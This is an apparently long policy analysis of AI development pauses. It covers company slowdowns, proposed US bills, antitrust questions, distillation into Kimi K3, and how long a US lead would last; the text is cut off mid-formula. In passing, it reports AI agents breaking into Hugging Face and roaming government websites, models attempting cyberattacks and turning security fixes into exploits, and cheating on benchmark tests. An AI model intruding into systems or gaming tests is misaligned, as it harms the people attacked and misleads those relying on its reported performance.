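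No public data show who gained from OpenAI's pauses. Measuring the gains would require weekly market shares or revenue, or a record of which business customers changed supplier and why. Even then, annual contracts would hide much of the effect, because a customer who decided to leave in September might not do so until the following year. Download counts for open-weight models would also be hard to interpret, because those models were improving quickly for other reasons, and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 alone could have changed the counts.

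There is also little reason to expect that customers reacted to the training pauses themselves, since someone using ChatGPT in late September had the same product as the week before. The news that came with the pauses, about the break-in at Hugging Face and agents roaming government websites, gave customers more reason to worry. If some of them left OpenAI that autumn, the incidents may have been the cause, and the pause may even have persuaded others to stay.

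These cases cannot show what a national pause would do for China either. When OpenAI stopped, Anthropic and other American developers were free to continue, so the most advanced American models could keep improving and Chinese companies still had new ones to learn from. A pause covering every American company would end both. It would also have to last longer than 11 days to serve much purpose.

Anthropic also slowed down, two months after OpenAI's September pause. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei said the main aims were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Epoch AI's index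 rises about 1.6 points in six weeks at its average rate. OpenAI could use that time to pull ahead, but any effect on Anthropic's position will not be visible until the delayed model is ready for release.

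## Whether the company appeals and US bills of 2026 would protect today's leaders

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both called for ways to slow the whole industry, and members of Congress proposed laws that could do it. Critics suspect such rules would benefit the companies asking for them. But the companies usually asked for less than the headlines suggested, and some rules would hurt them.

### What the companies asked for

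On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They did not ask anyone to stop yet, although Fortune (2026) described the piece as urging an industrywide pause. Quartz reports their argument that one laboratory stopping alone would mainly change who leads. A credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same conditions and check on one another. Otherwise, they wrote, "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

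The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause invited suspicion because the company had filed confidentially that week to sell shares to the public, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes the coincidence.

The employees' letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later passed 1,300. The Decoder points out that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow AI development, and that they disagreed about much else. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both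 companies endorsed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a count from that evening of 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google (1.9 percent). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines also signed. A pause could keep their employers behind the three leading companies, so commercial interest does not explain their signatures very well.

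Amodei went further on 12 September. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of misbehaving agents might do. The essay proposes three steps:

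- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training, so he was calling for a slowdown. Altman answered the same day, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026): "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. He also said that the shift towards safety would have downsides but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitments for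 xAI.

Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that in December Amodei backed an actual pause, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and warned against the United States delaying alone. The September essay had already promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's account of the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

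Amodei's condition is that nobody stops unless Chinese developers stop as well, which makes a pause much safer for the incumbents. If verification works, a pause does not make Anthropic lose ground to China. Smaller steps, such as Anthropic's delay to its next model, remain possible without China.

### How a pause could protect the incumbents

Suppose a leading company earns $100 from customers, spends $40 serving them and spends $50 developing its next models, leaving a profit of $10. If a pause ends the development work and the customers stay, the profit could rise to $60. The actual gain would be smaller because the company would still have to pay for chips it had bought or rented for training. Any company that spends heavily on new models would save money in the same way.

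In normal competition, a company could not keep those savings for long, because a rival would use the time to train a better model and win its customers. During a pause, the rival would not be allowed to train that model, even if it had found a better method.

Compliance costs add to the leading companies' advantage. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 4 percent of the revenue of one earning $500 million. Anang Mittal, a former Republican congressional staffer, expects the largest companies to help write the rules as well. In *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, he argues that any real pause requires the government to define the banned activity, measure dangerous capabilities and decide who deserves an exception, and that officials would need the leading companies' expertise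 for all of this. He compares the result to the License Raj, India's system of permits and quotas after independence, under which big firms hired lawyers, cultivated friends in government and turned their licences into a competitive advantage.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, applies the same suspicion to Amodei's essay. He believes that Amodei is sincere but that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. The government would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. This advantage is probably small against OpenAI, which matched the promise on evaluators within a day. It would be larger against a company that would have to hire its first safety staff.

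### How the incumbents could lose

The $60 profit depends on customers continuing to pay the same prices. They pay a premium for the best models because few companies have them. If other developers can still catch up with the frozen frontier, the premium shrinks each time one does. In the example, the incumbent's profit falls back to $10 once its revenue halves. The pause would then have given it a year or two of high profits, followed by a worse business than before.

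Chinese developers would be the first to catch up if only the United States paused. Mittal makes this point too, noting that about seven in ten new open-model releases in 2026 built on Alibaba's Qwen. This weakens the claim that a pause would grant the big companies their wildest dreams, because a US-only pause would protect Anthropic from a start-up in California but not from Alibaba. Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Mittal is criticising, had called for the United States and China to pause together. If China complied, that would remove much of the Chinese competition and better protect American incumbents.

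Today's leading companies have also raised and spent money expecting rapid growth. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Shareholders who pay that much expect revenue to grow far beyond today's level. If a pause prevents the company from developing the models that were supposed to bring that growth, its data centres have to earn back their cost by running existing models.

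The stock market gives a rough test of whether investors think a slowdown would help today's leading AI companies. AI stocks fell in the days after the September appeals, according to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations. The fall suggests that investors did not expect a slowdown to help, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares yet, and the warnings of danger may have worried investors as much as slower progress did. Martin sees the market as a strong incentive against slowing down, even for executives who sincerely want to. Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, while Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's.

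Whether a pause protects incumbents also depends on what would happen without one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns in its response to the July letter that a leading company that automates its own research could open a growing gap between the models it uses internally and those available to everyone else. The claim that a pause helps incumbents is therefore most convincing if challengers are otherwise about to catch up.

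### Whom each kind of rule favours

A capability ceiling at today's frontier would restrict the incumbents first, since only they are close enough to reach it. Everyone else could keep training until they caught up, as they could have under the 2023 proposal to stop at GPT-4. After a few years there would probably be more companies at the top, competing mainly on price. A ban on all large training runs would protect the incumbents much more, because challengers could not catch up.

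If the rule reserves a minimum share of compute for customers, it favours companies that already have many customers. Suppose the minimum is half. A company that already uses half its compute to serve customers does not have to change anything. A challenger that puts 90 percent into research must cut this to 50 percent and find buyers for the rest, which a new laboratory without a product may be unable to do. With a minimum of 90 percent, both would have only a tenth of their compute left for research, so the larger company would also have to cut its research substantially.

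IFP proposes a milder version of this idea. The government would define in advance when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. If a company crossed that line, it would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also wrote the IFP report, want the plans to preserve the companies' commercial viability. That would make the companies more willing to cooperate. It would also protect their business, though not necessarily their technical lead.

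A licence makes a developer obtain permission for each new model. In June, Amodei proposed something close to this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, using the US aviation regulator as his example. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would have to pass outside tests for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block any model that failed. Leading companies can accept such tests fairly easily. By July, their chief executives broadly agreed on outside testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

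Small companies could be exempt. California's AI safety law, SB 53, does not apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei has said that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. That is a fair answer to the accusation that Anthropic wants to burden small start-ups, but a weaker answer to Mittal, because SB 53 only requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, which does not stop anyone from catching up. A licence based on compute would also cover a well-funded start-up with almost no revenue, the kind of company most likely to challenge Anthropic.

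A ban on new data centres helps whoever already owns some. Existing compute becomes scarcer and more valuable, and a challenger has to rent it, perhaps from a competitor such as Google. The owners can still train stronger models on their chips, so the ban slows AI development rather than pausing it. But they also lose their planned growth, and developers abroad can buy the chips that American companies no longer have room for. IFP calls such a ban draconian because it would slow AI research while also preventing the use of new compute for anything else.

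Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, suggested a rule that openly favours challengers. The company with the top-ranked model would have to stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it for such research. Howard says that "by definition" the frontier would not advance (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the second-best company could use the leader's model to overtake it, and the restriction would then move to the new leader. Although the rule would prevent any company from building a large lead, it would be a poor way of stopping progress. Howard does not want to slow AI down, and was pointing out what a leader who did could offer.

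### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward four main proposals, none of which is law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) is the source for the details of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) is the main source for the other three.

| Proposal | What it would do |
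|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits; pause advanced AI development; create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Create a regulator that can evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Create a similar regulator and require its approval before the release of an advanced model |
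| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Create a similar regulator, place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these bills that would impose a pause outright. It would preserve the incumbents' lead over American challengers if the incumbents could keep selling their current products. But if the title of Reason's article is right and the list of precursor traits covers today's AI, the incumbents would have the most to lose, including their best products, and developers with weaker models would gain customers. The definition of a precursor therefore matters more to Anthropic and OpenAI than the pause does. In November Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the bill with Sanders, prioritized a narrower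 ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would be easier for the incumbents to accept because it would leave their existing products on sale.

The FRONTIER Act would change the ranking least. The version introduced in July requires developers to explain publicly how they decide to use a new model internally, to send the government regular confidential reports on the risks of that use, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. This paperwork would be a nuisance for a small company but would hardly keep it from competing. The power to block a dangerous model could matter more, depending on how often the regulator uses it.

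The MONITOR Act would require a licence for release. A leader waiting for approval could still move ahead in private, opening the gap that worries IFP. A delay would do more harm to a challenger that needs revenue from its next model to fund the one after than to a company with several successful products.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the slowdown that Amodei described, and its effect depends on whose growth it limits. If a leader scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a challenger scores 160, limiting each developer to seven points of improvement a year would preserve the 14-point gap for as long as the rule lasts. If the limit applied only to models that would set a new record, the challenger could catch up at full speed. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, during which the best score would rise by about 21 points at its recent average rate. A leader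 would have good reason to get as far ahead as possible before then.

The liability rule could help large companies, which can pay a judgment that would bankrupt a small one. But a company with few assets has less to lose and may take more risks. Using government evaluators would address one of Karpf's main objections to Amodei's plan. Karpf argues that inspectors inside banks are effective only because the law requires them. Karpf also argues that evaluators will not stay independent if they depend on Anthropic's goodwill and could earn several times as much by joining its staff. Government evaluators would have legal backing, but they might still leave for the higher salaries.

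Fist and colleagues set out five criteria for judging measures that prepare for pacing. One is that a measure should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Another is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. These criteria can conflict, because a rule that rewards caution tends to reward companies that can afford large safety teams. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules do well on both, and Fist and colleagues recommend them. The MONITOR Act is riskier because an official who decides which models may go on sale can favour some companies over others. Amodei's own proposal includes protections against political favouritism for this reason. Sanders and Casar's bill would leave less room for favouritism if it made no exceptions, but a new department would probably have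 to decide many borderline cases.

### Coordination and antitrust law

The companies could also agree on a slower pace among themselves. In the *Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on frontier laboratories to do this immediately. The statement was published nine days before Amodei's essay. The lawmakers wanted a jointly negotiated framework that third parties could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

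Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one to limit output. State lawmakers cannot waive the federal rules. Laboratories were worried about this before the 2026 appeals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes their concern that working together would attract regulators' attention, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what the law allows. Amodei now wants a narrow US waiver for conversations about safety, which the government would not need to join. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European Union could not grant an equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. American companies that sell in Europe might therefore face legal trouble there even with a US waiver.

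*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". That suspicion is reasonable if the exemption covers release dates, prices or research budgets, because the companies could then save money by competing less. An exemption only for sharing test results and reports of dangerous behaviour would give them few opportunities to do so.

A private agreement would also protect the incumbents less than a law, because it binds only the companies that join. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI slowed down, Meta or a new start-up could keep going and overtake them. The four would then have to abandon the agreement or ask the government to impose it on everyone. Amodei's plan may need the government's help even earlier, because it includes limits on the speed of progress, and permission to discuss safety would not by itself make an agreement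 on those limits legal.

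## Kimi K3 and how far open-weight models depend on the frontier

A pause protects the lead of today's leading companies only if no developer outside it can match their models. Chinese developers of open-weight models are the most likely to catch up, and much of the evidence about them comes from Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. If K3's ability comes mostly from American models, open-weight models might stall soon after the American ones stop improving, but if Moonshot did most of the work itself, open-weight models could catch up and keep improving.

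### What Kimi K3 could do

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. In its release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It still beat one or both of them on many tests:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
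| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Moonshot ran K3 at its highest effort setting. Some of Fable 5's scores include answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 refuses a request.

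Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) puts this at 40 percent less than Opus 4.8. The saving is smaller in practice because K3 tends to use more tokens on a task. K3 outranked Opus 4.8 in a general comparison by the evaluator Arena and came first in Arena's test of front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website.

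Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, took a view similar to Axios' headline. He wrote that K3 had overturned the belief that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability and reported weaker results a week after its release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models could exploit about 20 of them to run any code on the target, but K3 could not do this with any. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models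 and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI measured the general lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated its index on many random resamples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

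That period ended before K3 appeared. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial index score between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which would put K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Raschka counted a gap of about three months for K3.1 Pro in December, which suggests that the gap has since narrowed, though the methods differ.

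Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind in April. Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April without putting it on general sale, and Mowshowitz judged that K3 was still solidly behind it in July.

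The lag also varies by skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking shortly before K3's release, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent hacking estimate of six to seven months, from October. It also lists a lag of about seven months at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-weight model from November that is first or second in its class on most programming and computer-use tests, but well behind the closed models on expert scientific reasoning.

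### What distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the single token the teacher picks. MindStudio, a software company, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not give customers this full set of probabilities, so an outsider has to train on finished answers instead.

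Training a model on another model's written answers can transfer reasoning ability, not only style and tone as MindStudio says. DeepSeek used this method to pass much of its R1 model's reasoning ability on to smaller models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes that these smaller models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters and were cheaper to run.

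A follower can also use the stronger model to grade answers. The follower's model writes many answers to a question, the stronger model picks the best, and the follower trains its model on those. The follower's model can then learn from solutions that the stronger model never wrote, as long as the stronger model can recognise a good one.

Copying a stronger model's answers works less well when that model refuses requests or its developer hides its reasoning. Copying also doesn't provide the chips needed to train and run a large model. Most importantly for a pause, it can't provide solutions to problems that the frozen frontier models can't solve, so a developer that only copies can approach the frontier but has no obvious way past it.

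### Evidence that K3 drew on Claude

According to Chan, Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of running distillation campaigns. MindStudio cites Anthropic's figure of roughly 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so its accusations need support from other sources.

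Some of that support comes from K3's answers. Mowshowitz quotes a user who found that K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten. The researcher Jan Betley found that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question is about investing in Anthropic. A model might pick up Claude's name from text on the internet, but is less likely to pick up such a bias by accident.

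K3's poor results in hacking and mathematics are more ambiguous. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that they could be a sign of distillation. Fable 5 refuses many hacking requests, which would leave Moonshot with few good answers to copy. But Moonshot may have left hacking out of K3's training, as one commenter believes Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, made a rough guess at the sources of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, which Mowshowitz reproduces:

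| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning for benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning for common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating on tests | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |
| Real improvement on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Only 3 of the 15 points for distillation come from imitating Claude's answers. The other 12 come from using a frontier model to grade practice material or choose among K3's own attempts.

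*America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that if something like this is true, slowing American models would probably slow open-weight models everywhere, without a treaty. Leech's numbers are weak support for that, because they cover only K3's unusual benchmark gains, and Leech attributes just 15 percent of those gains to Claude. However, the numbers may miss a subtler kind of dependence. When an American company releases a product that works, its followers learn which ideas are worth trying, even if they never copy its model's answers. mtslive calls its argument speculation and would like someone to measure how much each foreign release depends on American models.

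### Evidence of independent work

Moonshot has published several methods of its own. *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced MuonClip, which keeps the training of very large models stable. Moonshot used it to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a run. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reported that a model learns better if it sees images early in training instead of near the end. For K3, Moonshot changed how the model handles long texts and how its layers share information. It says these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning training compute into ability.

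Other Chinese companies have made similar contributions. DeepSeek's R1 popularised very large open-weight models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design that Luong says is now standard at the frontier. DeepSeek also developed a way for models to process long texts with less computation, which Chan says Z.ai and others adopted. Chinese developers borrow from one another as well as from American companies, and would keep doing so during an American pause.

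Even distillation doesn't require an American teacher model. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3 and then distilled them into one model. An early version of K3 also did most of the team's work on speeding up its chips, so Moonshot already gets some help from its own AI.

Moonshot's main handicap is compute. Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size and expects Moonshot to need some time before it can make another such jump. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion.

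However, matching an existing model takes much less compute. Epoch AI's table gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 148, one point more than xAI's Grok 4, which was released about six months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, K2.5 used about 1/86 as much training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, K2.5 still needed only a small fraction of Grok 4's compute. Better methods and distillation could both explain the difference.

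### Whether open-weight models would stall or pass the frontier

Suppose every American company stops training and Chinese companies continue. If the Chinese companies make nearly all their progress by copying, they would slow down as the gap narrowed, as in Gan's model, and then stop improving. In that case, an American pause would work almost like a global one.

If open-weight developers make most of their progress themselves, they would reach the paused frontier only a little later than they would have without a pause, and then pass it. The more of its progress a developer borrows from the frontier, the longer it would take to catch up. But even slow independent progress adds up while the leader is paused, so only a developer that depends on the frontier almost completely would stall for good.

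The pause would not end distillation immediately either. Existing models would stay on sale, so Moonshot could keep distilling Claude until doing so no longer improved its own models. Stopping this would require a separate rule, and American AI companies disagree about one. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* describes a letter of 24 July that defends distillation as a widely used technique, signed by 235 companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

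The years 2023 and 2024 offer a rough test of whether open-weight models can catch up when the frontier barely moves. Cloutier and colleagues write that the frontier did not rise much beyond GPT-4 during that time, because OpenAI concentrated on making the model cheaper and faster. On their combined score, Meta's Llama 2 had 39.9 points in mid-2023, barely half as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than GPT-4. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up, with 94.1 points to 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

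They did not get the chance to show whether they could go far beyond it. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, and the gap opened again. Open-weight developers took about eight and a half months to match that model. Cloutier and colleagues find the same cycle three times, in which a closed laboratory makes an advance and open-weight developers work out how to reproduce it. The time they need has roughly halved with each cycle.

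This history suggests that open-weight models would catch up to a paused frontier. It is weaker evidence of what would happen next, because the large advances that began each cycle came from companies that would be paused. Mowshowitz thinks that China is deliberately following the American companies, and that taking the lead would be difficult, expensive and slow even if the United States paused completely. Moonshot's published research makes a permanent stall unlikely, but open-weight models could advance much more slowly beyond the frontier than they did while catching up.

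Open-weight models could also stall because their developers stop publishing the weights. Alibaba tried keeping its models closed, then returned to open weights. Mowshowitz thinks it did so because the models were not good enough to compete with other closed ones. A company that reached the frontier would no longer have that reason to publish. Mowshowitz also expects the Chinese government to restrict publication once it considers the models dangerous enough. In either case, China could keep gaining ground while the public had no newer models to download.

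### Adoption

Open-weight models can gain users long before they match the frontier. By March 2026, people had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site, according to Luong. That spring, the best open-weight models were about 8 index points behind the frontier. The number of versions is a weak measure of use, since it can include abandoned experiments as well as popular products.

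Much of the appeal of open-weight models is their price. Luong reports that Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on a leading index early in 2026, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. K3's discount is smaller. Still, Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI was selling to developers at the end of March.

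Publishing the weights also gets around Moonshot's shortage of chips. After K3's release, the company had to stop taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could run K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* also says that giving the model away could spread it far beyond Moonshot's own computers.

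Luong argues that adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which brings further adoption. This loop is weaker when customers run the models privately, because the developer receives none of their data, though it can still learn from modified versions that other people publish. During an American pause, Moonshot and Alibaba could therefore win many customers even if their research depended heavily on Claude, but those customers would not necessarily help them surpass Claude.

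### Published weights after a pause begins

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Nobody can now do to K3 what the US government did to Fable 5 in June. AISI points out that a developer that publishes weights also permanently gives up the ability to monitor users, ban them or repair the safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests.

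K3's published weights do not change, but people can get more out of the model by training it further, connecting it to better tools or letting it work longer on each task. The gap between GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same pretraining score, shows how much later training can add. A company that downloads K3 can skip the expensive pretraining and do only the later training, which might use too little compute to trigger a pause rule.

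People also discover new uses for existing models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A pause that began the day before would not have prevented this, because the model already existed.

Cost does limit who can do this with the largest models. Running K3 well requires racks of chips that cost $4 million to $6 million each, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, and training it further would take more. That rules out most individuals, but not governments, large companies or cloud customers. The cost of running a model of a given ability also falls with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

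A government can still make a published model harder to use. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. An earlier idea was to let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule would protect the incumbents' US sales during a pause, but customers elsewhere could keep using the models.

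### American and European open-weight developers

An American pause would bind American developers of open-weight models, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, but not their Chinese competitors. It would also bind Thinking Machines, which released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, the day before K3 appeared (Tunguz, 2026). It would bind the French company Mistral only if France or the European Union joined.

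A ceiling at today's frontier would do these developers little harm at first, because their open-weight models are still below it. They could keep improving their models and competing with Qwen and Kimi. A ban on all large training runs would stop that work, and businesses that wanted to run their own model would have to choose between an aging American model and a Chinese one that was still improving. Chan told Congress in April that the shortage of strong American open-weight models already leaves China an important way to reach users around the world.

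Congress could exempt open-weight developers to avoid this, but the exemption would need a capability limit. Without one, Google or OpenAI could continue frontier training by promising to release the model weights, and the pause would shift frontier development toward open-weight models, which are the hardest to control.

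## If the United States halts alone: how long its lead lasts

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an American pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly China would catch up. A pause would achieve almost nothing if China caught up within a month, but if catching up took several years, the United States could do a lot of safety work and restart before losing its lead.

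In August the AI Futures Project estimated this catch-up time at about a year, compared with a raw lead of four to eight months. It therefore expects a pause by one country to provide at most about a year of extra time, and an international agreement to provide years or even decades.

A year could still be valuable. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The estimate of how long the lead would last also assumes that China keeps going at full speed. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down too, because it also wants AI development to be safe, in which case the American lead would last longer.

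### Estimates of the raw lead

Other estimates of the raw lead mostly agree with the range of four to eight months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that China was six to eight months behind in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, published two weeks after the release of Kimi K3. CAISI reached its figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro by testing models in five fields and placing them on a common scale. An extra 200 points on that scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

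All these figures leave out unreleased models, so the real lead may be longer.

### Why catching up takes longer than the raw lead

If the United States halted, China would have less left to copy as it caught up, so its progress would slow. Gan gives a formula for this effect.

Suppose the United States and China advance at the same speed before the halt, with China six months behind. China's monthly progress is *a* + *d* × *G*, where *a* is a fixed amount from its own research, *G* is the remaining gap, and *d* is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month.

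Gan uses *u* for the ratio between the two parts at the moment of the halt:

*u* = *d* × *G* / *a*

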